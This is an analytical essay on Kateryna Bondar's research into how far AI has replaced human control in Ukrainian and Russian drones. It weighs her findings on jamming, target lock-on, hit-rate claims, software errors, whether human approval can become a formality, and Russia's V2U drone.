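# Kateryna Bondar on human control and the limits of autonomy in Ukrainian weapons

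## What Bondar found: autonomous functions, not autonomous weapons

Kateryna Bondar is a defence analyst who studies how Ukraine and Russia use artificial intelligence (AI) in their war, particularly how far software has replaced people in operating drones. She is a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She previously advised the Ukrainian government on reforms in defence, finance and innovation. Her CSIS biography also lists a post at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, where she managed technical assistance projects in the Ministry of Defence.

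Bondar estimated in June 2026 that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. Most of them depend on a radio link to a human pilot. Jamming cuts that link, so both armies want software that can do more of the flying, which raises the question of whether the software will also kill on its own. News coverage has often assumed that it already does, and Bondar's work is largely an attempt to check whether that is true.

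She began in November 2024 with *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a survey of the companies and government bodies involved. Her fullest treatment of autonomy followed in March 2025, in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In 2026 she wrote about the Russian side in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* and a companion study of Russian command systems. That June, she and Matt Mande addressed American policy in a CSIS brief, *Defining Autonomy*. In October, *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar 2026) traced what China's military has learned from the drone war.

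### The terms

Bondar takes her terms from the US military, which defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach a goal with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable conditions. An autonomous system works out how to reach the goal, rather than following steps that a programmer wrote in advance, as an automated system does.

"Autonomous weapon system" is a narrower term. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines it as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The definition depends on what the person still has to do, not on the type of machine. The department issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). A later presidential memorandum, issued in June 2026, ordered another update within 90 days.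 Governments have not agreed on an international definition.

A weapon can meet the directive's test for autonomy without being autonomous in the broader sense. A crude drone that attacks the first object in a given area that its software labels a tank would meet the test, since nobody intervenes after launch. But it might cope so badly with decoys, bad weather or a civilian lorry that few people would call it autonomous in the broader sense. Bondar's best-known finding concerns the broader sense, so a later report of a single "autonomous" attack would not necessarily refute it.

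A human *in the loop* must approve each attack before it happens, while a human *on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can stop it. Bondar does not always keep the two apart. In the March 2025 CSIS report, she uses "human-in-the-loop" for arrangements in which operators can override the machine, which is closer to being on the loop. Elsewhere she writes that a drone flying its last stretch under jamming continues without a human in the loop, although a pilot has already picked its target. The usual reading of her position, that a person makes the decision to strike, is fair, but readers cannot tell from the phrase "human in the loop" alone what that person does in a given case.

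### The finding of March 2025

Bondar wrote that autonomy "is not yet present on the battlefield in the war in Ukraine". She found only partial autonomy, in which software did one job well and people did the rest. Four months earlier, she had reached much the same view, describing military AI in Ukraine as experimental and mostly used in a supporting role.

The jobs fall along the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Much of the AI is used at the start, far from any weapon. A Defence Ministry team called Avengers trained models to spot Russian equipment in drone video, and the software helps rank incoming streams by how much is happening in them. Human operators still did most of the classifying and logging. Zvook, a network of microphones, detects drones and cruise missiles by sound and usually marks them on Delta, the army's shared digital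 map, within 12 seconds. Griselda, a text-analysis system, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and extracts names and places.

The functions closer to the weapon come as small add-on modules. One from the company ZIR is about the size of a bar of soap and contains a camera and a computer that can detect a vehicle or a soldier and lock on from a kilometre away. This is automatic target recognition, software that detects, classifies and tracks objects in sensor data. Another product, VGI-9, provides last-mile navigation, which means it steers the drone's final approach to the target. Before it takes over, the pilot guides the drone to the area, searches the video, confirms a target by eye and activates the lock.

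By early 2025, Ukrainian units had separate software for noticing, recognising and steering. In ordinary use, a person passed the result of each stage to the next. In Bondar's words, the functions "have not converged into a seamlessly integrated autonomous process".

In the report, Bondar mainly blames the technology for the absence of autonomous weapons. Sensors failed in harsh weather, and systems had trouble tracking targets that moved fast or hid under camouflage. She gave a slightly different answer that same month in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interview with Nover for the news outlet GZERO. She said that a builder could put a recognition chip and a flight chip on the same drone, which could then find and attack a target unaided, but that the military did not allow it because the software made too many mistakes. The two answers are compatible,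 but the second is more informative because it shows that such a drone could be built and that officers did not trust it.

Her own case studies support this. She reports that ZIR's developers could give a drone a mission to locate and destroy targets inside a set zone without a communication link. On paper, that is very close to the directive's definition. She gives no example of a unit using it that way in combat, and her finding is best read as a claim about what forces had fielded, since engineers could build more. Even that claim may need qualifying. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a report, which surfaced only in June 2026, of a lethal test without human oversight near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024.

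### How she knows

The evidence consists of dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and eleven case studies, most of which concern a single product. Some of the material is close to first-hand. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, gave CSIS a demonstration in which the pilot flips one switch, a red square closes around a moving truck and the software takes over the flight. A drone operator described how he prepares for long-range missions. Much of the rest is what companies told Bondar about their own products, which they have a reason to describe favorably because they want orders.

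In the summary of the March 2025 CSIS report, Bondar states as a finding that AI "replaces 99 percent of human labor" in fields including sound and text analysis. In the body of the report, the figure is an estimate for Griselda alone, from its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin. The estimate may be right, but nobody independent appears to have measured it.

Bondar's main finding, that the complete autonomous weapon is not ready yet, deserves more confidence than the performance figures around it, at least as a description of ordinary practice at the front. A founder who says that his module finds targets at a kilometre is advertising, but people in the same industry and the officers who use their products gain little by agreeing on this limit. The interviews don't prove the finding. Officers might play down a secret programme, and Ukrainian officials refused to discuss the technology in their long-range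 drones at all, so Bondar could have missed a classified exception.

### Why the claims ran ahead of the practice

Part of the trouble is that Ukraine had no definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in law or official policy when Bondar wrote. The nearest thing to a policy was a white paper from the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which had no legal force. Ukrainian sources often called a machine autonomous when they meant only that it was uncrewed or had some basic aid for navigation or targeting. A foreign reader who has the American definition in mind will therefore imagine that an "autonomous system" announced in Ukraine is much more capable than it is. At one point Bondar herself describes a VGI-9 attack as "fully autonomous", although the pilot has found, confirmed and locked the target beforehand.

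The loose use of "autonomous" has a practical cause. Bondar's interviewees told her that the Ukrainian military wanted above all to get soldiers out of direct combat, since Russia has far more of them to lose. Commanders shared this aim widely enough that it guided purchasing without any written strategy. A remote-controlled robot serves that aim well, so an officer trying to keep infantry alive may see little difference between an unmanned machine and an autonomous one, though the distinction is central to the law and ethics of the weapon.

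Bondar told Nover that she wrote the report because people at the front kept telling her, when she brought up autonomous weapons, "Come on, we're so far from real killer robots and AI wars." They also thought it was good that the world believed Ukraine was so advanced. This may explain why few Ukrainians hurried to correct the exaggerated stories, since a reputation for advanced technology is useful to a country that needs foreign money and weapons.

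### Lyptsi, the Lyutyi and the swarms

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without sending any infantry. They used dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through live video and often crashes into the target as a bomb. The ground robots, some with machine guns, cleared mines and fired on the Russians while the drones supported them from above. The surviving machines then returned behind Ukrainian positions. Bondar counts this as the first fully unmanned operation, but human operators out of the line of fire controlled the robots remotely throughout and made every decision.

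The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, is a harder case because software did play a major role in its operation. It has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful strikes on Russian oil refineries. Drones of this class have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border and then get past air defences, usually on a route of more than 1,000 waypoints. On some advanced models, an onboard computer works out the drone's position without satellite navigation by comparing the view from its sensors with stored satellite and terrain data.

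The Lyutyi could fly parts of its route in this way, but Bondar found that its final approach was mainly manual. Analysts and intelligence officers also did a lot of work before take-off. One operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages that set out the mission minute by minute, with satellite images and radar data. He said the target was more than 1,250 km away, the drone had to approach against the wind, and there were pipes and other structures in its path. He also said that the operation often went ahead without an optical channel, which presumably means without live video. It is unclear how an operator could steer a drone around pipes at that distance without a picture, and Ukrainian officials declined to say how the link works. The finding that the final approach was mainly manual relies heavily on operators' testimony and is less secure than the finding on Lyptsi.

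Swarms had not got beyond small experiments, and Bondar reported that Ukrainian forces had yet to field a true one. In a true swarm, the drones exchange information, make decisions together and adjust to each other as the mission changes. Flying many individually piloted drones at once is not swarming. In her November 2024 survey, Bondar had listed swarm operations among the areas where Ukraine was "making strides". Both statements can be true of a technology in trials, but the earlier one alone gives a more optimistic impression.

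### How many drones had AI

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, roughly 0.5 percent of the approximately 2 million drones the country produced that year.

Bondar cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that the figure of 10,000 covered only the drones that definitely had AI guidance, and that the real total might be much higher. The Fourth Law's module cost around $50 to $100 and fitted the common FPV frames, and dozens of manufacturers were already installing it, so an official order for "AI drones" might not count every drone that carried such a part. Bondar also estimated that Kyiv wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million drones, but the government had published no target.

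No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public, so the 2024 figure remains the latest reliable one. The Snake Island Institute's *Def Tech by the Numbers* (2026), a survey of the Ukrainian industry, reports that wartime secrecy keeps some data out of reach, which probably explains the gap. Published descriptions suggest that the use of AI has grown. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, which appeared after Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, cites a judgement by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. A year later, however, the journalist David Axe reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI targeting had reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range drones that hunt supply convoys from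 2026. Bondar wrote in the June 2026 CSIS brief that target recognition and navigation aids were "already routine" in Ukraine.

An increase in drones with AI functions did not necessarily mean an increase in autonomous weapons. In March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics, still described AI in Ukrainian defence as mainly human-in-the-loop. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that a growing number of systems ran partly on AI, citing The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, which acts after a human has selected the target. The tone had changed somewhat by October, when President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year, according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The 0.5 percent figure is therefore almost certainly far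 too low for late 2026, but the public evidence does not show by how much.

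## How jamming moves control from the pilot to the drone

Bondar begins her explanation of why drones carry AI with the radio link to the pilot, which she and Mande call the "tether" in the June 2026 CSIS brief. Most drones become useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts this link. Reuters reported in July 2024 that some fall out of the sky and others keep flying straight. At a public CSIS event in May 2025, Bondar said that the main function of AI on these drones was "overcoming jamming and spoofing" (transcript, *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*). Spoofing means sending false signals, for instance to make a drone miscalculate its position.

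### How the link breaks

A jammer broadcasts powerful radio energy on the frequencies that a drone uses and drowns out the pilot's signal. Bondar says Russian forces use portable devices to jam everything within about 200 to 300 m of a valuable object, and larger equipment, with its own generators, to disrupt signals over much wider areas. By late 2024, The Christian Science Monitor was reporting that portable jammers, once reserved for the most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. One reason, according to Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian drones who spoke alongside Bondar in May 2025, is that Russia's big vehicle-mounted jammers emit so much energy that they are easy to find and attack, so the army turned to jammers that a soldier can carry.

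The jammer's range determines what the software has to do. A local jammer affects only the end of the flight, so a pilot who can see the target from a kilometre away can choose it while the link still works, and the software only has to fly the rest. Long-range jamming can cut the link before the pilot has found a target, and then a module that follows a chosen target is no help. VGI-9 partly solves this with a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area, provided it can get that far.

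Some of the interference is Ukrainian. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that friendly jamming frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones.

The link also fails without jamming. Hills and buildings block radio waves, and more of them get in the way as a drone dives at its target. Relay drones can help, but crews don't always have one. Even a working link can be slow. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle driving at 80 km/h moves about 45 to 65 m in that time, so the pilot may be steering toward a place it has already left.

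### One strike, step by step

A typical strike with one FPV drone takes three to six people, according to the June 2026 CSIS brief. A pilot flies, another operator watches the sensor and jamming readings, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. This crew shares the work with software such as VGI-9, which manufacturers described to Bondar as one of the most widely used targeting systems.

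The pilot unlocks the targeting function with a PIN before each mission. On the way to the target area, the screen shows signal quality, so the pilot gets some warning of jamming. The crew can turn the drone around as long as they have a link to it, but not when it is in cruise mode under jamming, although at that point nobody has chosen a target.

During the search for a target, people decide both what the object is and whether to attack it. They can also drop the attack by not activating the lock.

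Activating the lock starts last-mile navigation, and the software takes over the flying. In The Fourth Law's module, TFL-1, one algorithm follows the target while another handles the flight, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The pilot has chosen the target, but the attack now goes ahead unless someone intervenes.

The pilot can intervene only while the link to the drone holds. A VGI-9 pilot can then make small corrections, for example to hit thinner armour, but Bondar does not mention a full abort. In its November 2025 study of drone warfare, KSE writes that the operator of a TFL-1 drone keeps the option to intervene, while Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes the same module as working on a "fire-and-forget principle". Both descriptions can be right, because once jamming cuts the link, nobody can correct the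 drone or call it off. The pilot is in the loop until the drone locks onto the target, at best on the loop from then until the link is lost, and out of the loop afterwards.

An FPV drone with a good link is unusual among weapons because its pilot can abort the attack in the last second. With the lock, the pilot loses that ability for the part of the flight under jamming, just as an artillery crew can't recall a shell. Gregory Allen, who hosted the May 2025 event, compared the lock to a heat-seeking missile's, except that it uses a camera image instead of engine heat.

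The lock may also give the software some influence over what the drone hits. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot with the call sign Mex, who credits the guidance with a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he set his mark two or three kilometres from a car, the system would adjust to the car. This helps when the pilot's mark is slightly off, but it also means that the pilot doesn't choose the target entirely alone, because the software infers what he probably meant to hit.

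### How long nobody can stop it

For illustration, assuming the drone flies at 20 m/s and the pilot locks on from 1 km away, the approach takes 50 seconds. A jammer that covers the last 200 to 300 m would leave the crew without control for the final 10 to 15 seconds. During the first 35 to 40 seconds, the crew can probably still intervene if the system allows it. In 10 to 15 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 to 210 m, so a civilian vehicle that was well clear of the target when the link failed could be next to it at impact.

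How long the crew has control after the lock depends heavily on the assumed lock distance, jamming range and speed. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reported in November 2025 that TFL-1 guides the final 400 to 500 m. At the same speed, this leaves about 5 to 15 seconds between the lock and the jamming, and a signal delay of two or three seconds would use up part of that. If long-range jamming covers the whole approach, the crew in the first example has no control during any of the 50 seconds. The assumed speed of 20 m/s is also probably too low. DroneXL (2026) reports that a drone with The Fourth Law's guidance can lock on from 1,000 m and hit a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, or about 22 m/s, and a drone flying at 20 m/s could not catch that vehicle from behind. At 40 m/s, all of these times would be half as long.

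### Do the success rates hold up?

Bondar's best-known figures, from her March 2025 CSIS report, are that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If every drone has the same independent chance of success, the average number of drones per hit is one divided by that chance, or 5 to 10 without autonomous navigation and about 1.3 to 1.4 with it. This is roughly in line with her own figures of eight or nine and one or two. Her summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" is right only if the starting rate is 20 percent. If it is 10 percent, they become seven to eight times more likely to succeed.

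The gain is much smaller for good pilots. Operators told Bondar that highly skilled pilots typically succeed only 30 to 50 percent of the time, so a rate of 70 to 80 percent is about 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. Much of the headline improvement therefore comes from average or poor pilots, who now get better results than experts used to.

A hit under software guidance may also be less likely to destroy the tank. Operators expect the drone to land within what they call a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weak spot. A pilot with a good link can circle the tank and pick that spot, so software guidance could increase hits more than it increases destroyed tanks.

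The numbers come from interviews. Bondar writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, which is better evidence than one company's marketing but still not a measurement. Very similar numbers had appeared eight months earlier, in July 2024, when Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, spoke to Reuters. He said that most FPV units hit their target 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, and predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80 percent. Bondar's report does not give enough detail to tell whether her interviewees were confirming his prediction from experience or repeating a figure that everyone in the industry already knew.

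The starting hit rate is uncertain too. Makarchuk gave 30 to 50 percent for most units, whereas Bondar gives that range for highly skilled operators and puts most missions with cheap FPV drones at 10 to 15 percent. Worsening jamming may explain the difference, since Makarchuk said hit rates were constantly falling. But if his figure was still right for ordinary units in early 2025, the typical gain was closer to a doubling than to the fivefold increase that the midpoints of her ranges imply.

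Later evidence does not settle the matter. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the success rate of ordinary FPV drones at 20 to 50 percent, based on data it calls fragmentary. In the test data RBC-Ukraine reported, all of the first 10 launches with TFL-1 hit their targets. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and a module with a true success rate of 80 percent would hit all ten about one time in nine. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, which covers a newer drone with the same module, reports a two- to fourfold increase in successful missions. Pavlov and Hunder's industry sources were more cautious in late 2025, saying the software often still needed improvement and its performance depended on battlefield conditions. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, in which the same pilots attack similar targets under the same jamming with and without the module.

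The Ukrainian military could justify buying the modules without such a test. razomua.media reports that TFL-1 adds about 10 percent to the cost of a drone. At that price, even a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate, the smallest in Bondar's range, would make each hit about a fifth cheaper. It is therefore much safer to claim that guidance helps than that it brings success rates to 70 or 80 percent.

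### The other pressures, and the cable

Bondar gives several reasons besides jamming for moving control from the pilot to the drone. FPV drones are hard to fly because the pilot has to control every movement by hand, whereas the popular Chinese Mavic stabilises itself. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Even good pilots struggle to hit moving targets, especially when the drone and the vehicle approach each other head-on and leave little time to correct. An army short of soldiers cannot easily spare three to six people for every drone.

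These reasons would remain even if Russia stopped jamming. They also make the success rates harder to interpret, because a module can raise the hit rate by correcting a novice's poor aim as well as by defeating jamming. The gap between ordinary and skilled pilots suggests that lack of skill accounts for a good part of the problem, although skilled pilots may also be better at avoiding jamming.

A better radio is another remedy for jamming. The American company Skydio built a more resistant model after the fixed-frequency drones it had sent to Ukraine failed under Russian jamming. Shield AI, another American company, at first relied on frequency hopping and stronger links for its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft. In a 2024 demonstration, a V-BAT flew 95 km into contested territory, found a Russian air defence battery and sent back the battery's coordinates. The aircraft carried software for working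 out its own position without GPS, but people received the coordinates and fired rockets at the battery.

Fibre-optic cable is the simplest remedy for jamming, and the one that counts most against any claim that jamming forces armies to adopt AI. The pilot controls the drone through a cable that unwinds behind it as it flies, so there is no radio signal to jam. In May 2025 Bondar called it the "much simpler solution" that Ukrainian developers found because AI was so hard. She said the connection was better than any wireless one and that manufacturers claimed ranges of up to 40 or 50 km, but that the weight of the cable reduced the payload. Bendett said Russia was the first to use such drones at scale, against the Ukrainian forces that entered its Kursk region in 2024. He said defenders could stop them only with shotguns or physical barriers.

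A fibre-optic cable lets the pilot keep the picture and the controls until impact, which removes the 10 to 15 seconds without control. According to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is one service with its own purchasing, so the proportion elsewhere may be quite different. Still, the figure shows that a large organisation under heavy jamming can choose to keep pilots connected to most of its drones.

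AI guidance kept spreading over the same period, which suggests that jamming wasn't the only reason for it. A cable doesn't make the drone easier to fly or reduce the size of the crew, and it can't be used for a strike hundreds of kilometres away. Bondar's causal account is most convincing if jamming is the most urgent of several pressures. Jamming makes a plain radio link unreliable, and commanders then choose between a cable, a better radio and software according to the range, the payload and the people they have.

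### Navigation only, or the choice of target too

In the March 2025 report, the software's job under jamming is to navigate the drone to a target that a person has already confirmed. By June 2026, Bondar and Mande were writing that the future required systems that could also find and identify the target themselves and choose how to strike it.

Whether jamming requires the drone to select its own target depends on when the link fails and whether the target can move. Against a local jammer, autonomous navigation is enough because the pilot has already chosen the target. It is also enough for a refinery deep inside Russia, which planners can choose weeks ahead. A truck on a road far behind the front is harder because nobody can pick it out before take-off. If the link is gone by the time the drone arrives, either the software selects a target or the drone returns without attacking.

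Drones for this case have begun to appear. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 investigation carried by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet can select its own target and can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to the pilot. Nine of the 13 strike videos the investigators examined showed attacks more than 80 km from the front line. Barros was describing what the drone can do, and the videos alone cannot show whether a person approved each target. A Ukrainian Defence Ministry description of long-range drones, reported by Euromaidan Press (2026), is also ambiguous. According to it, operators fly the drones first, and onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting" once the drones reach a designated area. "Targeting" could mean choosing a target there or just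 homing in on one that planners have already picked.

Reports from 2026 still describe short-range drones as taking over navigation from the pilot. Valle (2026) writes in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots fly the drones manually and that neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes TFL-1 the same way. The Fourth Law, which makes TFL-1, intends to go further. The five stages of its plan are last-mile guidance, automatic bombing, target selection, navigation without GPS and full autonomy, in which a pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on the map. According to KSE, the company had put the first stage into service by November 2025.

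In May 2025, Bondar doubted that Ukrainian firms could develop their AI much further on their own, a view she expected to be unpopular. They had built it mostly from open-source technology, she said, and had reached a "glass ceiling" that only much larger investment in research would break. The Hornet fits her view fairly well, since the Council on Foreign Relations describes the drone as supplied by the United States.

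Even for the truck far behind the front, jamming does not quite force commanders to let the drone choose the target. Satellite links such as Starlink are hard to jam, and Ukrainian manufacturers already build them into some drones, so a person could in principle still look at the picture and choose the target. If the satellite link also fails, a commander can accept that some drones will return or crash without attacking anything.

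## Why a person still approves the strike, and the reported exceptions

Ukrainian commanders accept that some drones will return without attacking, mainly because they fear what the software might hit if it chose the target. Bondar gave this explanation to Nover in March 2025. She said Ukraine "doesn't put ethical questions as the first priority" and had no rules limiting military AI, because it needed weapons that killed Russians efficiently. People in every branch she had spoken to, from front-line units to those running long-range strikes, told her they did not trust the technology yet.

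Bondar gave one example, in which recognition software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the error decided they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. She called human approval "more like a safety measure" than an ethical one. The incident explains the officers' worry, but she did not name the unit, the software or the date, and a single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

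### What the software gets wrong

A false positive is an object that the software wrongly labels as a target. How much harm false positives do depends on where the drone is searching. Suppose a program recognises 90 percent of real targets and mislabels 2 percent of everything else. Over a road where 10 of 1,000 objects are targets, it would flag 9 real targets and about 20 harmless objects, so roughly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Over a Russian position where 500 of 1,000 objects are targets, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be false. A commander can therefore learn little about a particular mission from a manufacturer's single accuracy figure.

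A false positive also has worse consequences in a weapon than in a warning system. Bondar reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, the microphone network. That is excellent for early warning, where a false alarm may only cause someone to switch on a radar, but it would be much more worrying in a drone that attacks whatever it flags.

Telling the two armies apart is harder than spotting a soldier. According to the March 2025 CSIS report, the ZIR module can identify infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, among other things. These categories don't indicate which side an object belongs to, and both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. A pilot may know things the camera can't show, such as that a Ukrainian squad moved into a treeline that morning.

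Software also misses real targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly failed in battlefield tests to detect targets that human pilots could see. This is a reason to keep a pilot searching the video, but false positives are more serious because they can kill friendly soldiers, while missing a tank wastes a drone.

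Error rates can also change quickly. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told the same outlet that after Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian air bases, the Russians put tyres and new paint on their aircraft, which could confuse recognition software. Officers can't easily predict such failures if they don't know which features of an image the model relies on. In the June 2026 CSIS brief, Bondar and Mande address this problem by pointing to tools that trace how a model reached a decision.

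### What happens when the errors become rarer

If commanders have a person approve strikes because the software makes too many mistakes, that reason weakens as the software improves. If the software became more reliable than a tired pilot with a poor video link, the same concern for safety would be a reason to remove the pilot.

Bondar's March 2025 report gives a firmer reason for human approval, which is that it keeps "critical ethical and strategic judgments" under human control. She expects people to stay involved where the stakes are highest, even if their role shifts toward supervision. Quantum Systems, a foreign drone maker working in Ukraine, described a similar policy of its own to her. The report and the interview are compatible if the report describes what human approval achieves and the interview describes why Ukrainian officers insist on it. Only the ethical argument would still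 apply if the software rarely made mistakes.

Some of those judgments don't depend on recognizing targets. A program could identify every tank correctly and still have no sound basis for deciding whether to destroy one parked beside a block of flats. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will displace human decisions about proportionate force and harm to civilians. Bondar's interview gives this worry some support. If officers ask only whether the software has found a real Russian target, better software will satisfy them before anyone has decided how much harm to civilians is acceptable.

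### Whether approval can become a formality

A person may also keep the formal power to approve attacks but lose the ability to check them. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* raises this objection using the example of Avengers, the Defence Ministry's video-analysis software, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets per week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate the targets, but exhausted analysts may start to "rubber-stamp" them.

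The volume alone doesn't prove that reviewers will rubber-stamp targets. Reviewing 12,000 targets a week at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time, which an army can provide. The danger is greater when hundreds of targets arrive during one attack, or when a reviewer has only the image that misled the software. The Cipher Brief says rubber-stamping has already occurred in other conflicts, including in Gaza, but gives no documented case from Ukraine. It proposes treating approval rates close to 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. Ukraine's approval rates don't seem to be public.

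Attacks can happen too fast for a person to review each strike, even when there are few targets. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented. A mistake in targeting a drone is also usually less serious than a mistake in targeting a person, although debris can fall on people and an interceptor could hit a friendly aircraft.

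Bondar's account of FPV crews answers the objection well for most strikes at the front. A whole crew works on one drone, and the pilot normally finds the target himself instead of approving a machine-generated list. Her answer is weaker for systems in which one person oversees many drones. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that requires people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If many drones reached that step together, one operator would have very little time for each.

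By June 2026, Bondar had accepted much of the objection. She and Mande write in the CSIS brief that people "cannot process the data volume or decision tempo" of future drone warfare, and that software will soon select and engage targets without an operator in the loop. That month, a senior Ukrainian official similarly predicted in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that networks of AI systems would speed up battlefield decisions. Bondar and Mande propose evaluating the software before and after missions. That could make its choices more reliable, but it would not give a person time to review each one, and the brief sets no minimum review time.

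### Russia's V2U

Bondar's best evidence that an army has already gone further is in her April 2026 CSIS report, where she concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat, the V2U. The V2U is a small winged attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and an estimated range of 40 to 60 km. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

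Much of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukraine. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* traces the information to captured drones that Ukrainian military intelligence examined and to Telegram posts by Serhii Flash. One post, from 16 May 2025, reported 30 to 50 sorties a day in three areas of the front. If that is right, the drone was well beyond a one-off trial. But Ukrainian intelligence is reporting on an enemy weapon in wartime, and Long War Journal treated its claims about the drone's AI as unconfirmed.

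The most important physical evidence is that the V2U drones Ukrainian forces intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communication system. Those intercepted in June and July had LTE modems, which can connect a drone to an operator through a mobile phone network. If nothing was lost in the crash and the later drones were typical, no one could have steered them or approved a target after launch. But the missing modem does not show that the drones chose their own targets, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates needs no operator link either.

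The V2U's onboard computer makes target selection possible. Analysts found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact AI processor, and the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open-source program for detecting objects in images. Bondar's March 2025 report describes the same type of processor aboard the Vector, a reconnaissance drone whose maker keeps people in the loop. The V2U also needs computing power to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. The detection program is therefore better evidence than the processor of what the V2U's designers intended.

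Accounts of how the V2U recognises targets differ. Bondar writes that it relies on contrast, shape and motion rather than an understanding of what the object is. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes it as looking for matches to stored images of valuable equipment, such as tanks and rocket launchers. A drone that attacks any moving vehicle-shaped object is far more likely to hit a civilian car than one that looks for specific military equipment.

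The most dramatic evidence is an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made a coordinated attack. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. But an observer would have to know the planned mission to tell that the drones had left it. The incident also predates the versions without modems. cUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components* notes that the V2U could also fly in FPV mode, so a human pilot could have chosen at least some of the targets.

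Coordination between the drones is the least certain part. Six or seven reportedly fly at different heights, scatter if air defences hit one of them, and then regroup. Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by markings on their wings. In the body of the report she says this interpretation "remains inferential", but the summary lists the use of markings among the observed behaviours. Even if she is right, the markings would show only that the drones can fly together, since a person could still have chosen the target before launch.

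Bondar writes that Russia kept developing and deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties, which is some evidence of how many mistakes it will tolerate. The casualties don't show whether a person or the drone chose the target, because drones with human pilots also kill civilians.

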